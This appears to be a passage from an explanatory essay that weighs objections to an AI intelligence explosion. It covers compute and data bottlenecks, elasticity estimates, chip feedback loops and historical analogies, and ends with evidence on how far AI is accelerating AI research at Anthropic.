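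The argument for an intelligence explosion allows for any amount of testing. One version of this objection, that nobody discovers much without testing ideas, rests on misreading the argument as a claim that a mind could become smarter by thought alone. In the explosion described in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, thousands or millions of AI researchers would take over work that already consists largely of running tests.

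The serious objection to a software intelligence explosion is that all the AI researchers would have to share a limited number of chips. As Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the objection, designing more experiments eventually makes no difference because no chips are free to run them. Ideas also get harder to find, so progress on a fixed stock of chips eventually slows down. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training of its models took the other 10 per cent.

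### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 80 go on work that AI can do and 20 on waiting for experiments. If AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 20 days, so it goes 5 times as fast. In general, if a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

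1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. When p is 80 per cent, making that part 10 times as fast speeds up the project 3.6 times, and making it 100 times as fast speeds it up 4.8 times. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement.

The limit on the overall speedup depends on how much of the work stays slow. If 5 per cent does, the limit is 20 times, and if 1 per cent does, it is 100 times. Amdahl's law therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but the slow part has to keep shrinking for the speedup to keep growing.

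*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the case where work that only people can do holds research back. As AI takes over some tasks, people move to the remaining ones, and doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. Using the paper's figure for how far tasks can substitute for each other in this way, automating 80 per cent of them would allow research to go up to about 62 times as fast, rather than 5 times.

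Approaching that limit takes a very large supply of AI labour, so the acceleration can sustain itself only if AI takes over human tasks quickly enough to keep raising the limit and software becomes efficient quickly enough to supply the labour. Each time cumulative research doubles, both the limit and the supply must more than double. Tadepalli estimates that the limit doubles 3.45 times and the supply 1.07 times, but the estimates are so uncertain that either could be below 1. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the paper's simulations. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so that figure is probably too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

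### Faster researchers and faster laboratories

Amdahl's law also explains why AI can make researchers much faster without making their laboratory much faster. If an engineer spends 40 per cent of the week writing code and starts writing it four times as fast, but meetings, planning and other work take as long as before, the engineer gets through the week's work only 1.4 times as fast.

The laboratory may gain even less. Suppose a team writes 10 experiments a week and has enough computing power to run 12. If everyone on the team became four times as fast at all their work, they could write 40 experiments a week, but the computers would still run only 12, so the laboratory would complete just 20 per cent more experiments.

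Staff who say in surveys that AI has made them several times as productive could therefore be right, even if their company's models are improving only slightly faster. They may also be counting work they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI. For example, an engineer who uses AI to make ten charts instead of one gains little if only one was needed.

If a company divides its budget efficiently, each input's share of the cost is a rough guide to how much a small percentage increase in that input would help. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. By that estimate, making every researcher 10 per cent more productive would add only about 3 per cent to total research effort.

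But the laboratory in the example doesn't have to leave 28 experiments in a queue. Its staff could spend the time they save choosing the best 12, or redesigning the experiments to use less computing power. How much this would help depends on how well labour can replace computing power.

### How well labour can replace computing power

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, they are complements, and research can't go beyond a certain speed however much labour you add. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, just as a haulage firm gains nothing from hiring more drivers if every lorry already has one.

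Forethought illustrates this with a standard economic formula:

speed of research = [½C^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here C is computing power and L is labour, and both equal 1 today. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means the inputs are complements. The table shows how many times faster research would go if labour increased and computing power stayed fixed.

| Elasticity | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
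|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same results as Amdahl's law when half the work gets faster. The elasticity hardly matters for small speedups. If every researcher worked 1.4 times as fast, like the engineer above, research would go about 1.2 times as fast at any elasticity in the table.

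Estimates for labour and capital in the rest of the economy imply limits of about 2 to 100 times today's speed. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between the two in US manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI has used that figure to argue that an explosion driven by software alone would stop before efficiency improved tenfold.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. In their model, if it is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if each improvement made the next so much easier that human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI's help. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

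Whitfill and Wu use 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing power can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu found that the companies did, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

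They then tried a second version, which assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. In this version, research depends on the number of such experiments a company can run, not on its total computing power. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

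The two versions give opposite answers because the first uses the price of computing power and the second uses the price of a full-sized experiment. Suppose computing power falls to a tenth of its former price, while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much of it. A full-sized experiment then costs ten times as much. In both versions, companies spend a growing share of their budget on computing. In the first, the share grows as computing power gets cheaper, which suggests companies are using it to replace labour, whereas in the second it grows as experiments get more expensive, which suggests companies can't do without them.

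Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training. This fixes the number of full-sized experiments at the same value for every company in every year. The second version therefore can't show companies running more or fewer experiments as prices change, and Whitfill and Wu warn that its estimate could be badly wrong.

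The first version has problems too. Calculating the price of computing power differently lowered the elasticity to 0.89. The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar across all such checks, but an elasticity below 1 indicates complements, while one above 1 indicates substitutes. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a margin of error that includes 1.

Whitfill and Wu have since co-written a paper with Cunningham and colleagues in which they call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

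### Getting more out of the same chips

Forethought argues that AI research has more ways around a shortage than manufacturing does, such as running smaller experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that researchers can learn what they need only from experiments near the size of the largest models. But over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments. If they were essential, software progress should have slowed, and Forethought holds that it didn't.

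This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but larger training runs may have helped sustain software progress. Cunningham and colleagues discuss findings by Hans Gundlach and others that improvements in algorithms have mostly benefited large models. If so, progress could fade once training runs stopped growing. Forethought concedes this in a later article. If software would improve only half as fast with training compute held constant, the returns parameter r would also halve, for example from 1.2 to 0.6, which could "very plausibly block" an explosion driven by software alone. However, companies may have developed algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build larger ones. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different algorithms.

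Better researchers could also choose better experiments, find mistakes in them before running them, and stop unpromising ones early. Estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers more intelligent. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they are about AI research rather than manufacturing.

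AI can also make chips do more useful work. According to Whitfill and Wu, AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. Many savings like this could add up, but this one is far too small to remove a bottleneck.

Forethought also notes that most economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or millions. That is a good reason not to rely on the figure of 0.7 from manufacturing, but it doesn't provide a better one. The article settles on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, partly because lower values imply limits on speed that its author finds implausibly low. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency)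 could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

The compute objection therefore remains disputed. In Forethought's range, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research 10 to 32 times as fast, so the exact elasticity would matter less at the start than later on. With an elasticity of 0.7, research would never become six times as fast.

### The chip loops

The objection is based on a fixed number of chips, but AI could also help to design and make chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training methods and data. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories.

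The table gives their rough estimates of the chance that progress would accelerate once AI did all the work in a loop. They assume that nothing like regulation or war interferes.

| Loop | Work AI must take over | Main delay | Chance for this loop alone | Chance with the earlier loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | All research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to adapt factories, and many more to make the chips | 65% | 75% |
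| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% |

The loops with the longest delays have the best chance of accelerating. For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that each doubling of research inputs has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. They expect fewer doublings from extra thinking alone, because the inputs measured included equipment as well as researchers. For chip production, they reason that twice as many robots could build twice as many new robots and factories, provided robots could do every step, including mining the raw materials.

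They expect AI to take over software research first, because it involves no physical work and AI companies can easily study how their own staff do it. Chip research is harder to automate because specialists pass much of the knowledge to one another, often outside AI companies. Advanced robotics will probably take longer still.

A stalled software loop could restart when more chips arrived, because they would allow larger training runs and more experiments. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software rapidly improves by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down. Progress later picks up through the chip loops, slowly at first and then extremely fast. In another, software produces no initial burst, and progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates as industry expands.

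A limit on software research from computing power therefore makes a very fast intelligence explosion less likely, but it doesn't rule out a slower one. The slower route depends on more assumptions. Robots would have to do a huge range of physical work, somebody would have to pay for the factories, and chip production would have to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, but steady growth like that would only keep progress going, not make it accelerate.

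Local opposition can also slow construction. In the first three months of 2026, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote from *The Economist*.

### Whether data would run out

Models also need data to learn from, and the most useful data often comes from human experts. A shortage of this expert data could become a bottleneck before an intelligence explosion begins. Forethought notes that there is plenty of data on writing code but much less that demonstrates good judgement about which research to pursue.

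Two further problems would arise once AI had matched human researchers. Today's models learn techniques from many human-written explanations and examples, but there would be none for a technique that AI had just invented. Once AI was better than the best human experts, developers could no longer improve its training data by copying what those experts do. AI would have to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or setting itself problems whose answers it could check.

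Forethought accepts that both problems would slow progress but argues that progress would still accelerate, because they would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. For example, if successive steps took 12, 8 and 5 months, making each one 50 per cent longer would give 18, 12 and 7.5 months, so each step would still be shorter than the one before.

This works only if the extra difficulty stays the same. Suppose r is 1.2, so that each doubling of software efficiency takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. If the growing difficulty of producing good data raised that ratio by 15 per cent, each doubling would take 1.02 times as long as the one before, and progress would slow down. Checking an AI's work might well become harder as the work moved further beyond what people understand. Forethought gives reasons to think AI could keep improving its data, but does not measure how the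 difficulty of doing so would change.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports views on both sides. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI to find ways of learning from much less data, as people do. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo needed vastly more data to train its self-driving cars. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson thinks that "the market economy will find a way".

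Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, replies that some of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Much of what people know about running research programmes, managing large computer systems and making chips is in their heads. Even if every employee at TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he thinks it would take months to collect enough data, and longer to learn how to use it. He expects delays like these to lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

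Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments where AI models learn by trial and error. He says a shortage of human experts limits this work, and that doing it too quickly will "just produce slop". His experience is good evidence about current methods, but he acknowledges that the limits could change.

Reed and Davidson disagree mainly about how long an explosion would take. A delay of several years would count heavily against a prediction of superintelligence within months but fit easily into the decades that Chalmers allows. To show that the need for data would prevent an explosion altogether, a critic would need evidence that data gets harder to produce with each generation of AI, fast enough to cancel out the improvement in the researchers.

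### Slow tests in the physical world

Some tests take a long time no matter how intelligent the person running them is. If a medical trial has to follow patients for five years, a brilliant researcher may design a better trial but still has to wait five years for the results.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates this kind of limit with agents that test ideas one after another. More intelligent agents are better at choosing which idea to test next. In this model, an agent that picks the best idea 90 per cent of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 per cent of the time. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always picked the best idea needed about 95 times as long to finish, although the problems also differed in other ways.

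These results largely follow from the simulation's design. Intelligence affects only the choice of ideas, so a more intelligent agent can't invent a quicker test, run several tests at once or learn more from each result. Real researchers do all three, but they can't always avoid waiting, and the simulation shows how much waiting can slow progress even with excellent choices of ideas.

This objection is weaker for AI research than for medicine, because most AI experiments run entirely on computers. Luuk also accepts that these limits are weaker in purely digital fields. The closest thing AI research has to a medical trial is a large training run, which takes months, but better software and faster chips could shorten it.

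AI could therefore become much better at AI research while improving slowly at work that depends on physical tests. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and expect it to help most in fields where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as software and mathematics. It would be enough to keep the software loop going, but it wouldn't necessarily produce superintelligence. It still might if AI researchers found a way for models to learn new fields from very little data, which Cunningham and colleagues consider possible.

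## Why earlier self-improving systems did not explode

Engineers already use computers to design better computers, and scientists use the results of science to do more science. Neither loop has exploded. Several critics infer that AI improving AI wouldn't explode either.

### Chip makers and corporations

Ramez Naam, a software engineer and novelist, made the argument about chips in a 2010 article that Vinding quotes. Intel designs its processors on computers that get faster as its chips improve. Faster computers let it run more detailed simulations, and its design software takes over more of the engineers' work. Naam counts Intel's staff and computers together as a self-improving superintelligence. Yet Intel's and Google's growth has slowed as the companies have got bigger. He concludes that in the real world, negative feedback tends to slow positive feedback.

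Yudkowsky had answered the point about chips two years earlier. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he describes a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 annual interest. The bond raises the man's income only once. To get compound growth, he would have to keep reinvesting the interest.

Yudkowsky tests whether a feedback loop is strong by imagining a sudden change in the product and asking how much the rate of progress would change. If Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, he guessed, chips might take 19 months to double in speed instead of 18. With computers from ten years in the future, they might take 17. If the engineers were instead software running on Intel's chips, as in his 1996 speed example, and robots and the rest of the economy sped up with them, chips from six doublings ahead would make their research 64 times as fast.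 A technical obstacle that took ten years of work to overcome would then delay them by about eight weeks.

One reader objected that engineers couldn't simulate the latest chips on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky guessed that clusters of old machines could do it, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. The history of chip research is better evidence than his guess, because each doubling of transistors took more research effort than the last, even with faster computers. The loop that Naam describes was therefore too weak to keep progress steady by itself, let alone speed it up.

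Intel's history shows that a feedback loop doesn't have to cause an explosion. Robin Hanson made the same point in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, and Yudkowsky agreed that a loop with poor enough returns slows down or stalls. But we can't learn from Intel what would happen if the product replaced the engineers.

Naam's comparison with corporations is weaker. *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a Gizmodo debate between Dvorsky and Naam, includes Naam's claim that companies are superhuman intelligences that pursue their own growth and haven't had a fast takeoff. Dvorsky responds with the dangers of AI and doesn't address the comparison. He could have replied that Google's revenue depends on how much advertisers will spend, so slower revenue growth is a poor measure of its ability to do research.

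Companies also get less out of each person as they add people. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of players who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters. One game is weak evidence, and thousands of copies of an artificial researcher would also have to coordinate.

Naam accepts that machines smarter than people are possible but doubts that they could design their successors quickly. In a later essay, which Gwern quotes, he supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Given a fixed amount of time, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. With no deadline, the AI could still double its intelligence, but each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, which corresponds to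 a returns parameter of 0.5. Progress would slow down, as Naam says, but he chose the square by analogy and didn't measure it.

### Science and civilisation

Chollet extends the argument to civilisation as a whole. He says that our ability to design AI lies mostly in our shared tools and knowledge, which have long been improving themselves. Robots build better robots, empires use their armies to conquer more territory, and investors reinvest their profits. In each case, he argues, some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck, so progress is linear or levels off. His main example is science. He estimates that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, that mathematics moves no faster than it did in 1920, and that medicine has improved at a steady rate for decades.

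Yudkowsky replies that world GDP has grown exponentially, which refutes Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems do not. He is right, but this gives little support to Good's argument, because steady exponential growth isn't an explosion and the economy grew partly because the population did.

Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress looks linear, but that depends on the measure, and nobody has a unit for progress in physics. In the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet rejects counts of published papers, which he says reflect the resources that science consumes. That is reasonable, but judging discoveries by their significance also involves choosing a scale, as with Felten's chess ratings. A historian who ranked advances in chip making by importance might find steady progress over the same decades that the number of transistors on a chip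 grew exponentially.

The choice of measure doesn't remove the whole problem. Many more people work in science now than in 1920, so if progress has been roughly steady, each scientist contributes less than before. This supports the view that ideas get harder to find, but it is weaker evidence about machines, because nearly all the extra effort came from people with the same kind of brain as their predecessors.

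Chollet denies that this matters. "Our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process", he writes. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast but still had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. He may be too optimistic, since Forethought's range implies that a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress only 10 to 32 times as fast. But if Chollet were right, the researchers would gain almost nothing, which is hard to believe when their work consists largely of writing programs and interpreting results.

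Yudkowsky blames the linear progress of science on the limits of human learning and, without offering much evidence, on bureaucracy. Chollet himself observes that as knowledge grows, scientists need longer training and work in narrower fields. Every newborn has to start from nothing, whereas developers can copy a trained model in full. The part of the slowdown that comes from human learning might therefore not apply to machines, though they would still face harder problems.

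### Billions of people

The physicist David Deutsch thinks AI is nothing special for a simpler reason. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he writes, "We already have billions of humans". If general intelligence could cause an explosion, those billions of general intelligences should already have caused one.

Muehlhauser answers that digital minds have advantages over brains because they can run faster, copy themselves and coordinate their goals. Copying is the clearest advantage, because better software lets a company run more artificial researchers on the same chips. The self-improvement loop depends on AI progress adding researchers in this way. Very few of the billions of people Deutsch cites do AI research, and AI progress does almost nothing to increase the number of people.

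On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch argues that people can close any hardware gap with machines by adding more hardware, and that there are no concepts people could never grasp. Nobody can yet add hardware to a brain the way a company adds chips to a data centre. Even if he is right that people could eventually understand any concept, an explosion could consist entirely of ideas they can understand, arriving faster than they can read about them. His view is a better objection to Vinge's event horizon than to the intelligence explosion.

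### Chimpanzees and humans

If computers and science left the brain unchanged, evolution is the obvious place to look for the effect of a better brain. Yudkowsky points out that a chimpanzee has about a quarter of our cranial capacity and 95 per cent of our genetic material, yet it can't do in four years what a person does in one. He infers that fairly small changes in the design of a mind can have enormous effects. He also answers Chollet's claim that body, environment and culture limit every mind by arguing that they limit chimpanzees too, and humans still became far more capable.

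That is a good answer to the claim that no mind could greatly exceed ours, but weaker evidence that the next improvement would have a similar effect. The LessWrong author rwallace, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argues that our ancestors made an unusual jump because they already had highly developed brains and lacked only the ability to use symbols. Muehlhauser replies that calculators process symbols better than we do and don't rule the world. This misses the point, since calculators lack the highly developed brains that our ancestors already had. His better reply is that AI is lopsided too, so supplying a missing ability might cause a jump there as well.

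The comparison with human evolution also gives no support for a fast explosion. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, holds that our ancestors were barely people for most of our species' history, and that this was not because their brains were inadequate. Meyer, in *The Intelligence Explosion*, reports a related argument by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas that every earlier intelligence explosion was social. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing and law later stored knowledge in institutions. On both accounts, people needed not only good brains but also knowledge that took a very long time to accumulate. Artificial researchers would start with that knowledge, so they might not have to wait. But we can't infer from human evolution how fast they would improve, because our ancestors never redesigned their own brains.

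### One firm or the whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about cases like these in late 2008. ("Foom" is their slang for very rapid self-improvement.) Hanson begins with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. UberTool keeps the improvements to itself and plans to keep improving the tools until it can take over most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

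The closest real case Hanson knows is that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create tools that would help people make better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and Hanson sees no sign that its tools had made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. He argues that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He therefore expects progress in AI to be spread across many contributors too.

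Yudkowsky expects a single system to pull ahead. He thinks Engelbart failed because his tools did too little to speed up the invention of the next ones, and that a system that improved its own thinking would speed up its further improvement much more. Hanson agrees that one contributor has occasionally displaced all the others, since our form of life seems to have eliminated every rival. He says that farming and industry spread more evenly because information leaked to competitors. Katja Grace adds that humans overtook other species when species shared almost no relevant information, whereas people share a great deal.

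Engelbart's case is good evidence that clever tools aren't enough to cause an intelligence explosion, but it isn't evidence of what would happen if machines did the inventing. Thousands of small insights also don't have to come from thousands of organisations, because a company that ran a million artificial researchers would have a large research community of its own. Whether it pulled ahead of other organisations would depend on how well it kept its discoveries secret and how much it gained from theirs.

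An intelligence explosion doesn't require any company to pull ahead. Suppose ten AI companies of equal size copy one another's discoveries within weeks, so that each improvement speeds up research at all ten. If returns are high enough for one company to accelerate, the ten together can too, and they start with ten times as many researchers. Yudkowsky says that from outside it matters little whether the work is done by a hundred agents or one, provided they act coherently. Hanson's objections to UberTool are strong arguments against one firm taking over the world, but an economy of many contributors could still produce superintelligence.

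### The long record of economic growth

Vinding argues that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. This goes too far, since AI software could improve very quickly while farms and power stations changed slowly. But the economy is the largest self-improving system we know of, and it has a much longer history than computing.

Hanson describes that history as a few periods of steady exponential growth, separated by jumps. In the debate he says that at most three bursts of mutually improving tools have substantially changed the world's growth rate. By the doubling times that Hutter quotes from him, farming sped up growth about 280-fold and industry about 60-fold. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. However, two jumps are very few to generalise from, and the pattern does not show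 that AI would cause a third.

Other researchers fit a single hyperbolic curve instead. In 2020 David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model with random variation to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. The median date at which output reached infinity in his model was 2047. As with von Foerster's population formula, the infinity isn't a forecast. The early output figures are also rough reconstructions, so they can't settle whether growth rose smoothly or in jumps.

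The usual explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output. Since about 1960, however, growth has slowed. Population growth peaked at around 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. World output grew by around 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and around 3 per cent in the 2010s, so its doubling time rose from about 15 years to about 23. If output had followed a simple hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047, it would have grown about three times as fast in 2020 as in 1960.

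Anyone who extends the old curve to predict an explosion therefore has to explain why growth didn't follow it for sixty years. Defenders can say that richer families had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to many more people who might have ideas, and that AI would restore the link because a company with more money could buy more artificial researchers. This explanation fits the record, but the forecast then depends on whether machines can do the research and how quickly returns diminish, and we can't learn either from the old curve.

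Vinding adds that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth declined slightly. He estimates that most engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 per cent of their maximum physical efficiency, so even brilliant engineers could double that efficiency only once or twice. People could still build more engines and plants, but that takes materials, energy and time. His figures are a good reason to doubt that better AI would quickly make the whole economy grow explosively. They have little bearing on AI software, whose efficiency has already doubled many times.

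## Measuring whether AI speeds up its own development

AI systems now do part of the AI research at the companies that build them, so those companies can start to measure the effect, which historical growth data can't show. Their figures are relevant to three claims that people often confuse: that AI does much of the work of developing AI, that it makes AI progress faster, and that the speed-up sustains itself. All three must be true for an intelligence explosion to happen.

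Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on some scale of capability, and AI then takes over 80 per cent of the company's coding. The models may still gain only 15 points a year if coding wasn't holding the research back. If they gain 30 points a year instead, and the company hasn't also sped up its hiring or chip purchases, AI has probably made progress faster.

To find out whether the speed-up sustains itself, the company would have to stop adding staff and chips and keep measuring the yearly gain. If the gain kept rising, each improvement in AI would be speeding up the research more than the growing difficulty slowed it down. If the gain fell to 25 points and then to 20, the speed-up would be fading. Nobody has run this experiment, because AI companies keep buying chips.

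### Code written by AI

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post, that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is good evidence that AI does much of the coding but weak evidence about the pace of research, because the percentage counts every line equally, however much it contributes to research.

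The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much it speeds up programmers. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a chip, have long written nearly all the instructions that computers run. They made programmers far more productive, but you can't tell by how much from that share. AI can also raise its share by writing code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

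The amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled what each researcher gets done (Kwa, 2026). He notes that others at METR disagree.

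The answer depends heavily on how much coding contributes to research output. In one standard kind of economic model, a researcher's output is a weighted product of coding and everything else. If coding has a weight of 40 per cent, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. With a weight of 20 per cent, it multiplies output by about 1.5. Kwa also assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold rise in code is equivalent to a fourfold rise, and at the 40 per cent weight output is multiplied by about 1.7 instead of 2.3.

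In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This measure is better than counting lines of code because it covers research as well as coding. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the work that Claude leads may be the easier part. Anthropic said in its June post that large gaps remained when Claude had to use judgement in choosing goals.

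### Two unpublished papers

A better way to find out whether AI can do the rest of the job is to give it a real research question and see what it produces. The question has to be new, or the answer may have been in the model's training data. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave AI agents the central question of each paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agents' work.

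The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. This result matches what Anthropic said about Claude's judgement. Abilities this uneven could leave people choosing the experiments while machines write the code.

Two papers are a very small sample. If agents could answer half of all such questions, they would still fail both a quarter of the time. The graders had also spent months on their own approach and might have judged a different one too harshly. The agents worked alone, whereas researchers who use AI normally correct and redirect it. The study is therefore some evidence that AI couldn't yet do research by itself in July 2026, but it doesn't measure how much AI was speeding up the people who used it.

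### Asking the staff

Companies often measure whether AI speeds up its own development by asking their employees. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that.

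People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on real tasks from their own open-source projects, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. The programmers expected AI to speed them up by 24 per cent. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer, yet the programmers still believed afterwards that AI had made them 20 per cent faster.

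That trial used models that are far out of date, so it doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today. METR (2026) repeated the trial. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4 per cent less time. METR thinks the real gain by early 2026 was probably larger than in the first trial, but it calls its data very weak evidence of its size, because the people and tasks in the trial were not typical.

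A twelvefold gain would mean finishing a task in 8 per cent of the usual time, a far larger speedup than any in these trials. Anthropic's internal models are much newer than those tested in the trials, so some of the difference may be real. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one employee isn't the same gain for the company. METR (2026) had found similar faults in May when it reviewed the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report: too few people, coarse questions and a framing that could sway the answers.

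METR (2026) still recommends that AI companies run better surveys, since they are cheap and can cover things that no benchmark measures. Surveys could also reveal a trend if respondents always exaggerated by the same factor. The rise from about 6 to 12 at Anthropic would then mean that the true gain had doubled in a few months. But nobody knows whether the factor stays the same when a new and exciting model arrives.

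### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence so far on whether AI speeds up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It avoids most of the problems above by measuring the models instead of the work. METR staff had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. They studied test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers and measures of algorithmic efficiency, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

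METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On both indices, even a steady gain in points means exponential progress on other measures. Naam's rule of thumb is that a gain of about five points on Epoch's index doubles the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. That length would double every four months at 15 points a year, and every two months at 30 points a year.

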